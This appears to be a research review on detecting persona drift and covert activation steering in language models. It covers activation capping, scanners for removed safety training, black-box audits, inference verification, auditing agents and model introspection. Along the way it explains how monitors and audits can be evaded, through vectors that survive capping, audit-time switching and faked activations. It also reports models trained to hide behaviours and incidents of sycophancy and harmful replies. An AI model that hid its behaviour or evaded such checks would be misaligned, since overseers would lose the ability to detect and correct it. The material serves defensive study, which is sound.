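Persona drift is movement away from the default character during a conversation, without any deliberate edit. To study it, the researchers invented 20 users, five for each of four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. One language model came up with 20 topics per user, and another played the user for up to 15 turns. This produced 100 conversations of each kind for each model tested. The researchers repeated this with three different models playing the user.

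Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional support and philosophy moved all three models well away from it, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, perhaps because users asked for particular voices, and Llama moved furthest in discussions of AI subjectivity.

The model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. That message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away.

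The movement can also reverse. In one case, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen's projection fell. After several requests for ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused about half the time when the user asked about getting a fake passport, though it had consistently given unethical information earlier. A low projection may partly reflect what the user has just asked for, so an operator can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

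*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and reports persona drift in long sessions where models work as coding agents. The size of the drift varied widely, and neither the model family nor the use of reasoning predicted it. The drift showed mainly in behaviour related to identity and style. Compacting the context, which shortens the record of a long session, didn't reliably reset it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the more reassuring result for shorter conversations, since 15 turns of coding help is much less work than a long agent session, but it does mean that operators shouldn't exempt coding from monitoring.

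### How well the projection predicts harmful answers

Operators care about drift mainly because it may lead to harm. To measure the connection, the researchers paired each of the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 opening turns. They recorded the projection of each opening answer, then followed it with each of 440 harmful requests. Lower projections tended to precede a higher rate of harmful answers on the second turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude.

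Squaring these figures shows that the projection explains roughly 15–27% of the variation in the rate. Each rate is an average over 440 requests, which removes much of the noise, so predicting whether a single answer will be harmful should be even harder.

A single axis can't do much better than this because many characters unlike the Assistant are harmless. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers were rare near the Assistant end of the axis, so a high projection is better evidence of safety than a low one is of danger, at least when a prompt has set the character. This may not hold under steering, which can push activations into combinations that no prompt produces.

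### Activation capping

The same projection can trigger a correction. Activation capping leaves the activation alone when its projection on the Assistant Axis is at or above a limit τ, and otherwise raises the projection to exactly τ:

h ← h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

Here a has length 1. With τ = 5, a projection of 3 becomes 5, and a projection of 7 stays at 7. As with clamping a sparse autoencoder feature, the amount added depends on the starting value.

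The researchers tested capping with many limits and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% succeeding.

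Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreak prompts and benchmarks, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new ones. They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, the original Llama's reply had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply acknowledged the signs of serious distress.

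Capping probably acts during normal use too, although Anthropic describes it as a light touch that acts only when activations leave their normal range. The paper sets the limit at about the Assistant's average projection. If ordinary answers spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below the limit and be adjusted slightly. The benchmark results suggest that these adjustments do little damage.

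Capping also doesn't undo every harmful vector. In a model with two numbers per token, let the Assistant Axis be (1, 0), the limit 5 and a normal activation (6, 0). Adding a steering vector of (−3, 4) gives (3, 4), which capping changes to (5, 4). The model looks like the Assistant again on that axis, but the 4 added by steering remains. An operator who uses capping should also record the projection onto the axis before the correction, because afterwards it can't fall below the limit.

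### A few drifting conversations, or a vector in all of them

An operator needs different calculations to detect natural drift and a steering vector added in the serving software. Drift affects some conversations and may begin partway through, while the vector affects every conversation from the first answer but may be too weak to stand out in any one of them. The numbers in this part are invented.

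Suppose that 100 conversations in a million drift badly, and that the monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal conversations. It would correctly flag 90 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only about 8% of the alarms would be real, so a reviewer would have to read about twelve flagged conversations, on average, to find one that had drifted.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common drift is. If 10,000 conversations in the million had drifted, the same monitor would raise 9,000 real alarms and 990 false ones, so about 90% would be real. An operator whose model rarely drifts therefore needs a much lower rate of false alarms or a second check that takes little compute, such as another model that reads the flagged conversations.

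Now suppose instead that somebody adds a weak vector to every conversation and shifts each score by 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of conversations above the alarm threshold rises only from 0.10% to about 0.19%. Almost all the steered conversations pass. But the average of n independent scores varies √n times less than a single score, so over 1,000 conversations the shift amounts to

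z = 0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3

standard errors. Chance would practically never produce a value that large.

The average is almost useless for finding the 100 drifting conversations. Their scores would have to differ from normal by about 4.4 standard deviations for 90% detection, but across a million conversations a difference that large moves the average by only 0.00044 standard deviations.

| Check | 100 of a million conversations drift | Every conversation shifts slightly |
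|---|---|---|
| Alarm for each conversation | 90 real alarms among about 1,090 | Alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.19% |
| Average score | z ≈ 0.4 over a million conversations | z ≈ 6.3 over 1,000 conversations |

The z-score of 6.3 is correct only if the conversations are independent. If they came from 20 users with 50 conversations each, and scores from the same user had a correlation of 0.05, z would fall to about 3.4.

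A change in what users talk about is a bigger problem. Suppose that emotional conversations score one standard deviation lower on the Assistant Axis than the rest, and that their share of traffic grows from 5% to 25%. The average then falls by 0.2 standard deviations without any steering, the same drop that the weak vector causes. This could happen in practice because the user's latest message strongly influences the model's position on the axis.

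To rule out a shift, the operator can ask the deployed model the same questions every day and compare the scores. This works only if the operator has scores from before the steering vector was added. An outside auditor can't rely on this check if the operator is the one steering the model, because the operator could switch the vector off whenever the test questions appear.

### Ordinary updates also move the scores

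Developers often replace models, which can shift a monitor's scores even if nobody has changed the model's character. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Their probes flag harmful prompts rather than traits, but the same problem could affect a trait monitor. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with another public version of it without changing the probe or the threshold.

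Across 18 tests on 16 such updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. The usual measure of ranking, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so an operator who checked only that measure would have missed the change in false alarms.

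As with steering, if an update raises all scores by the same amount, their order stays the same but more of them cross a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim found that the spread of the scores changed too. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine tests of the first phase, without any new labels.

For a trait monitor, however, the same repair could hide the shift the operator is trying to detect. If someone adds a steering vector at the same time as an update, resetting the threshold makes the steered scores the new baseline, and the alarms stop even though the vector is still there. It would be safer to find out why the average moved before adjusting anything, for instance by running the new weights in separate software that contains no steering hook.

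### Scanning for altered safety training

Some people change a model's weights to remove its refusals and then publish the modified model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner meant to detect such changes from the model's activations in 10 to 40 seconds. The scanner uses pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, with 16 pairs for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests that call for refusal.

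The scanner records the activation at the last token of each prompt. For each concept, it takes the difference between the two group means as a direction and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections of the two groups, and s is the spread within the groups. A separation above 3.5 counts as intact safety training, 2.0 to 3.5 as a warning, and below 2.0 as a sign that safety training is missing. This check needs no reference model. An optional second check compares the scan with one from a clean copy of the model. The model passes if the two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the separations differ by less than 20%.

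Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and gave each one 20 harmful requests. Some of the results for the harmful-content concept were these:

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same, refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 100% |
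| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 1.39 | 95% |

To estimate accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds on 13 of the 14 models and classified the remaining one, repeating this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. Calling every model intact would have scored 50%, because half were ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Two of the four errors were serious. The scanner passed the altered Gemma and DarkIdol, though both answered nearly every harmful request. The other two errors were less serious. The scanner disagreed with Mistral's label as a safety-trained model, but the model's behaviour was consistent with the scanner's result. The scanner also rated the altered Llama as worse than its label, which would still have alerted an inspector.

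Individual readings are also uncertain. Across the 14 models and three concepts, 62% of the confidence intervals included the threshold of 3.5.

Messenger reports that the second check catches the altered Gemma, but the numbers don't clearly support this. The cosine with the clean model averaged about 0.83 across the layers, and the separation differed by about 15%. Both figures pass by the scanner's own standard. The cosine fell to 0.70 at some layers, so a stricter rule could have caught the model. But the paper compares the clean models only with themselves and with altered versions, so it doesn't show how often a stricter rule would flag a legitimate update. Neither check catches DarkIdol, and Messenger recommends combining the scan with tests of behaviour.

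Activation steering is outside the scanner's scope because it leaves the weights unchanged. Running the scanner on a model while somebody steers it might not help either. If the software adds the same αv to every prompt, both group means move by the same amount, and the vector cancels out:

(m₊ + αv) − (m₋ + αv) = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of the two groups. At the steered layer, the direction and the separation stay exactly as they were. The scanner looks for a change in the difference between two groups, whereas a projection monitor looks for a change in the level of the scores, so passing one check says little about the other.

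An auditor with a clean copy of the weights and access to the recorded activations could do better. Running the clean model on exactly the same text and subtracting its activations at the steered layer leaves

h′ − h = αv

apart from small rounding differences between machines. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, (3.5, 2) − (0.5, 2) = (3, 0), which is the steering vector times its strength. Unlike a projection monitor, this comparison doesn't require anyone to guess the trait. It does require the operator to hand over genuine activations, so it suits a company checking its own servers better than a customer who distrusts the company.

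### Monitors in production

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of activation monitoring in a commercial product. Shire and Kim cite a statement by Google researchers that their findings informed the use of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for cyber misuse and finds that they work well alongside classifiers that don't read activations. But it studies only the model's input text, and it reports that probes still perform poorly when inputs differ from those used in training. Such a probe detects a user who asks for malware, but it isn't designed to detect a model that has become callous towards an ordinary customer.

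Trait monitoring appears to be at an earlier stage. *The Assistant Axis* suggests real-time monitoring in deployment as future work and calls the use of capping in production an open challenge. Visitors to Anthropic's public research demo can watch the projection change as they chat with an open model, but Anthropic's summary mentions no such monitor on its commercial models. It is unclear whether any developer runs one on live traffic, since a company could do so without announcing it.

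## Can a shift be detected from outputs alone?

Customers, regulators and outside researchers usually can't record a model's activations, but they can send prompts and read the answers. Some providers also return the probabilities of a few tokens. With enough answers, outsiders can often tell that a service has changed, or that it differs from a reference copy of the model. Showing that somebody is steering the model is much harder, and researchers have tried most of the available tests only on other kinds of change.

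### Why checking the weights isn't enough

A regulator could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte of a file, from the provider's weights file and compare it with the hash the developer published. A match would rule out fine-tuning of that file but not steering, because steering leaves the file unchanged.

The answers don't show where a shift comes from either. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls this the inference attribution problem and gives a short proof. Suppose a model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, but the service produces them 80% and 20% of the time. Adding log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 to the first word's logit and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 to the second's gives exactly this result. A different model that assigns 80% and 20% without any adjustment gives the same result, so a customer can't tell the two systems apart, however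 many words they collect.

The proof covers edits to the logits, and Camargo extends it by analogy to activation steering, hidden prompts and other parts of the system. The extension seems reasonable, since some other combination of weights and instructions could usually produce the same answers as a steered model. Extra information, such as open weights or token probabilities, narrows the possible explanations for those answers.

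Camargo therefore proposes checking the whole serving process. The service would run on hardware that can sign a record of the software it is running:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here H is a hash, θ the weights, I any edits to activations or logits, S the sampling settings, C the serving code and t the time. A fuller version would also cover the hidden system prompt and any document retrieval system. The provider would log every change, and independent auditors would compare the log with what the provider declared.

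To rule out undeclared steering, the record would have to cover every file the software loads, because a hash of the code alone could miss a vector stored separately. Customers would also need assurance that their requests go to the machines in the record. Even then, the signature proves only that the declared process ran, and that process could include a manipulative steering vector.

### How people noticed the GPT-4o and Grok shifts

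Users noticed two of the best-known shifts of 2025 by reading the models' outputs. In late April, people complained that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter them and endorse bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company blamed changes in training, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings, and said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, where readers saw them almost immediately.

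*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other, in July. Neither OpenAI nor xAI mentioned activation steering as a cause.

Less conspicuous changes can take longer to identify. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, even though the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

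None of these sources documents harmful activation steering in a public product. Camargo argues that covert steering is feasible, but says the paper doesn't show any major provider doing it. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an outsider who noticed a steered model's behaviour would have no direct way to identify the cause.

### Repeating a trait test

The most direct way to look for a harmful shift is to ask a service the same questions at regular intervals, score the answers for the trait, and compare them with a stored baseline. Berg and Lulla compared steered and unsteered answers in a similar way, but they already knew which answers were steered, while an outsider has to determine whether anything changed.

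The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues shows what regular testing might cost, although it measured accuracy on algebra questions rather than a personality trait. They compared five models with altered versions of each, asking 100 questions ten times. The test distinguished original from altered models with an AUC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Running it every hour at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $332 a year. DailyBench, an independent project that ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

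The altered models had been fine-tuned, pruned (some weights removed) or perturbed with random noise, but not steered. A trait test would be more useful for finding a callous model if the questions bring out the trait and the judge is reliable. Questions that work on prompted personas may not be enough, since the same persona can behave very differently when steered.

### How many answers a trait test needs

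Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to a set of test questions are manipulative, and an auditor wants to detect a rise to 6%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, known as 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of answers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. Substituting 0.02 and 0.06 gives

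n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 370

The auditor needs roughly 370 answers from each version. About seven would be manipulative before the shift and 22 after it. If the stored baseline is so large that its rate is practically certain, about 140 new answers are enough. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 answers per version.

Frequent testing also increases the sample size needed. An auditor who tests every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged model. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5% requires a much stricter threshold, which raises the daily sample from 370 to about 1,030.

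Judge errors weaken the test further. If the judge misses half of the manipulative answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured rates become about 2.0% and 3.9%. The auditor then needs about 1,170 answers per version to detect the same rise.

These calculations assume independent answers, so the auditor needs many different questions rather than hundreds of repeats of a few. Both versions should also receive identical wording, because small changes can greatly affect the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a question about spreading xenophobia. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

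### Estimating rarer behaviour with steered models

Some harmful behaviour is too rare for this kind of test. Detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.06% would take about 39,000 answers per version, yet a service that answers millions of questions would produce such behaviour hundreds of times. Angell and colleagues show how easily ordinary tests miss it. They sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, first taking each model's single most predictable answer and then 10,000 random ones. A request counted if it produced at least one harmful answer:

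| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To reduce the number of answers needed, they used importance sampling, a method for estimating rare events. They steer a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this copy, and then correct for the difference:

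risk ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

k is the number of sampled answers, h is 1 if the judge labels an answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer in the original and steered models.

In a hypothetical example, one harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the steered copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be that answer. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate of its probability in the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Five hundred answers from the original model would not include it about 95% of the time.

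If the steering is too strong, the copy will mostly write answers that the original would almost never give. To avoid this, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch from the copy to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using 10% of the requests.

The method's estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested in two models with 20 leading but harmless questions. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the trait was rarer.

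The smallest estimates are less certain. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests whose samples included no harmful answer, so it can't confirm a risk of one in a million. Errors by the judge also affect the estimates.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among new requests. If one request in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a set of 1,000 requests will include at least one such request with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Predictions made from 30% of their paraphrased requests were close to the results for the other 70%.

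This research uses a steered model as a sampling aid to estimate the risk of an unsteered model. The method also requires the model's weights. An outsider could use it on a public copy of an open model, but to measure a steered service, they would need the probabilities that the service assigns to its answers.

### Does the service match the reference model?

An auditor can test whether a service produces the same distribution of answers as a reference model, rather than test for a particular trait. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test that compares answers to the same prompt, position by position.

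Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 20 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the model and one from the service match at only 14. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the two sources were identical, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate the distance.

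With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services running Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

The tests covered quantisation, watermarking, fine-tuning and replacement with another model, but not steering. There is some reason to expect the method to detect steering too, because a change made for one purpose can affect unrelated outputs. A model fine-tuned on code gave detectably different continuations of Wikipedia text, and Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector measurably changed predictions on neutral text. A vector that the provider adds only in certain conversations would be harder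 to detect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to resellers of access to commercial models. It warns that passing doesn't prove that the service is faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that try to evade an audit by answering only some requests with a different model. It recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't treat auditors differently.

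Honest providers also differ from one another, because they use different sampling settings and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that two earlier tests had no power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers, using 200 requests, once their thresholds allowed for these differences. Its own method measures how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model:

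z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability. The method chooses the temperature that centres the scores for the whole batch around zero, then counts answers with z above 3. It detected 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. It detected nothing in one setting, where the replacement was an older version of the same model.

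This design could be poorly suited to detecting steering. A weak steering vector applied to every answer would shift the whole batch, and the temperature adjustment might remove part of that shift. The method also treats default system prompts as legitimate variation, even though a system prompt can give a model a harmful trait. *CertClaim* (2026), which studies coding agents, similarly argues that existing audits either accuse honest providers or miss modified versions of the claimed model.

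### Watching a service for changes

If there is no reference copy, an outsider can compare a service with its own past. Chauvin and colleagues did this in 2025 by sending the single letter "x" and recording the log probabilities of the possible first tokens in the answer. These fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the test compares their averages across repeated requests. On the same altered models as the algebra test, it performed as follows:

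| Method | AUC | Hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, so the researchers couldn't confirm how many of the alarms were real.

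Only 23% of the services researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for them by finding prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model's logits can then make one token far more likely than the other. If two tokens are tied and one's logit rises by 0.05, that token becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.01, but only about 5% more likely at a temperature of 1. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and put its cost at one-thirtieth that of earlier methods that use only the output text.

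Chauvin and colleagues didn't include steering in their 2025 tests. The 2026 paper's theory concerns small changes to weights, but a steering vector that shifts the logits should break a tie just as well. Neither method would detect a vector added only after the first token. They also can't detect steering that was already present when monitoring began, since nothing changes afterwards.

### Checking tokens with a shared random seed

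Inference verification compares a service's output with that of a trusted copy of the model much more closely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) uses the fact that a computer's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, their models should choose almost exactly the same tokens.

The auditor feeds the provider's answer into the trusted copy and checks each token. Suppose the copy gives tokens A and B logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed produces random additions of 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1 for A and 1.8 for B, so the copy would choose A. If the provider returned B, the mismatch is 0.3. Small differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but in these experiments more than 98% of tokens matched. The method distinguished 4-bit quantisation from honest service with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

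The main comparison covers two kinds of quantisation, a wrong seed and a wrong temperature, but not steering. A steering vector that changes which tokens the model selects should also produce mismatches, because the trusted copy runs without it. The auditor needs the weights, the complete input and the sampling settings, so the method works best for open models. At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a shared seed.

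Under some verification methods, the provider sends compressed activations with each answer. These methods are easier to evade. A provider could write an answer with a steered model, run the clean model on the finished text, and send the clean activations, which would match the text perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is true of any text produced in an unauthorised way. Checking the tokens against a shared seed prevents this evasion.

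### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model and tries to work out what is wrong with it, without needing to know the trait in advance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of 56 models for comparing such audits. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

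The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrate a behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained the resulting models not to disclose the behaviour when questioned. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

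| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, another model writes varied prompts. The target then continues raw text, writes what a user might say next, or completes an answer that someone else started. These tools work without activations but require an interface that accepts more than normal chat messages, so many customers would be limited to the methods in the first row.

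Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later reported that steering with an honesty vector raised the agent's identification rate from 42–44% to 83–91% in two groups of models trained on documents, but this tool needs access to the activations.

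All the AuditBench targets are fine-tuned, and only the auditor uses steering. A steered model might be easier to audit because nobody has trained it to hide its behaviour. But some successful tools probably work by revealing what the model saw in training. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the agent discovered this when the model produced simulated users who said they worked at Anthropic. If serving software added a flattery vector only for certain customers, the condition would be in the code, and the model would have no particular tendency to produce such users.

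The benchmark also doesn't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model, since every target has one and the agent is allowed ten guesses. Before relying on such an audit, a regulator would want results from both steered and unmodified models, with the agent unaware of which is which.

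## Can the model tell that it is being steered?

Someone who can't see a model's activations could ask it whether it is being steered, but steered models usually answer no. With special training, some models detect most vectors for concepts such as "bicycle" or "betrayal", but nobody has shown that they would detect a vector for a trait such as callousness. Detecting steering doesn't protect these models from it either, since steering worked on them more often than on models without the training.

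### Injected concepts in Claude

The best-known experiments tested Anthropic's Claude models. They appear in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) and in the accompanying paper, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

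A judge model counted a steered model's report as correct only if it was coherent, answered yes, and named the right concept. The yes had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that had already started writing about oceans could infer from its own text that it was being steered towards them.

Claude Opus 4.1 gave a correct report in about 20% of trials, and only at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions it normally answers with no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

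A vector can affect the model's answer without the model reporting it. With the "ocean" vector, for example, the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Strong vectors overwhelmed the model, and under "dust" it claimed to perceive a speck of dust. It detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most easily. Random vectors were much harder, and the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials even at several times the usual strength.

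The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had detected the concept. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to get a warning from a steered model.

### Signals that fade before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They fixed the text of a conversation's first exchange in advance, steered the model only while it processed that exchange, and removed the vector before asking about the injection. To detect the injection, the model had to use what it had stored about the earlier tokens, because it couldn't infer the injection from its own words or react to a vector that was still present.

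When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The difference was much larger inside the model, as measured with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer makes most likely. The signal emerged around layer 48 of 64 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, so an operator who reads the activations could see a "yes" that doesn't appear in the answer the customer receives.

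Adding a document about how models might access their earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection but to only 0.8% without one. But the same document produced false positives in 97% of Llama 3.3 70B's runs without an injection, so an auditor can't rely on the same question for every model.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation for the denials, based on Gemma 3 27B. Soon after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to it. Together they suppress later-layer "gate" features, which otherwise favour the answer "no". Resetting the main gates to their unsteered values reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

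Refusal training seems to make models more likely to deny that they are being steered. Removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms. The rates for unmodified models therefore understate what the models can detect.

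A vector added late in the model may also leave too few layers to turn the signal into an answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), models had to say which of five sentences the researchers had disturbed, and the correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20.

### What a "yes" means

Even when a model correctly says that it is being steered, it may only have noticed something odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often detect that a concept has been injected but can't identify it. They then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

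Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked models to distinguish between an edit to their activations, a prompt manipulated to make them talk about a certain word, and no intervention. The models failed, and Llama 70B attributed hidden edits to the prompt about as often as to its activations. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested did about equally well when they wrongly told it that they had changed its weights. A model that says it is being steered might be reacting to a strange system prompt, so its answer alone is poor evidence of steering.

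### Training models to notice steering

Models become much better at detecting steering when researchers train them to do it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models on vectors for 500 concepts, including objects, emotions, languages and professions. They built each vector by contrastive activation addition, comparing the concept with 152 everyday words such as "table" and "bottle". They added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt.

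In half of the detection examples, the model had to report and name the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. The rest had either no vector or a random one, and in both cases the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

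They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

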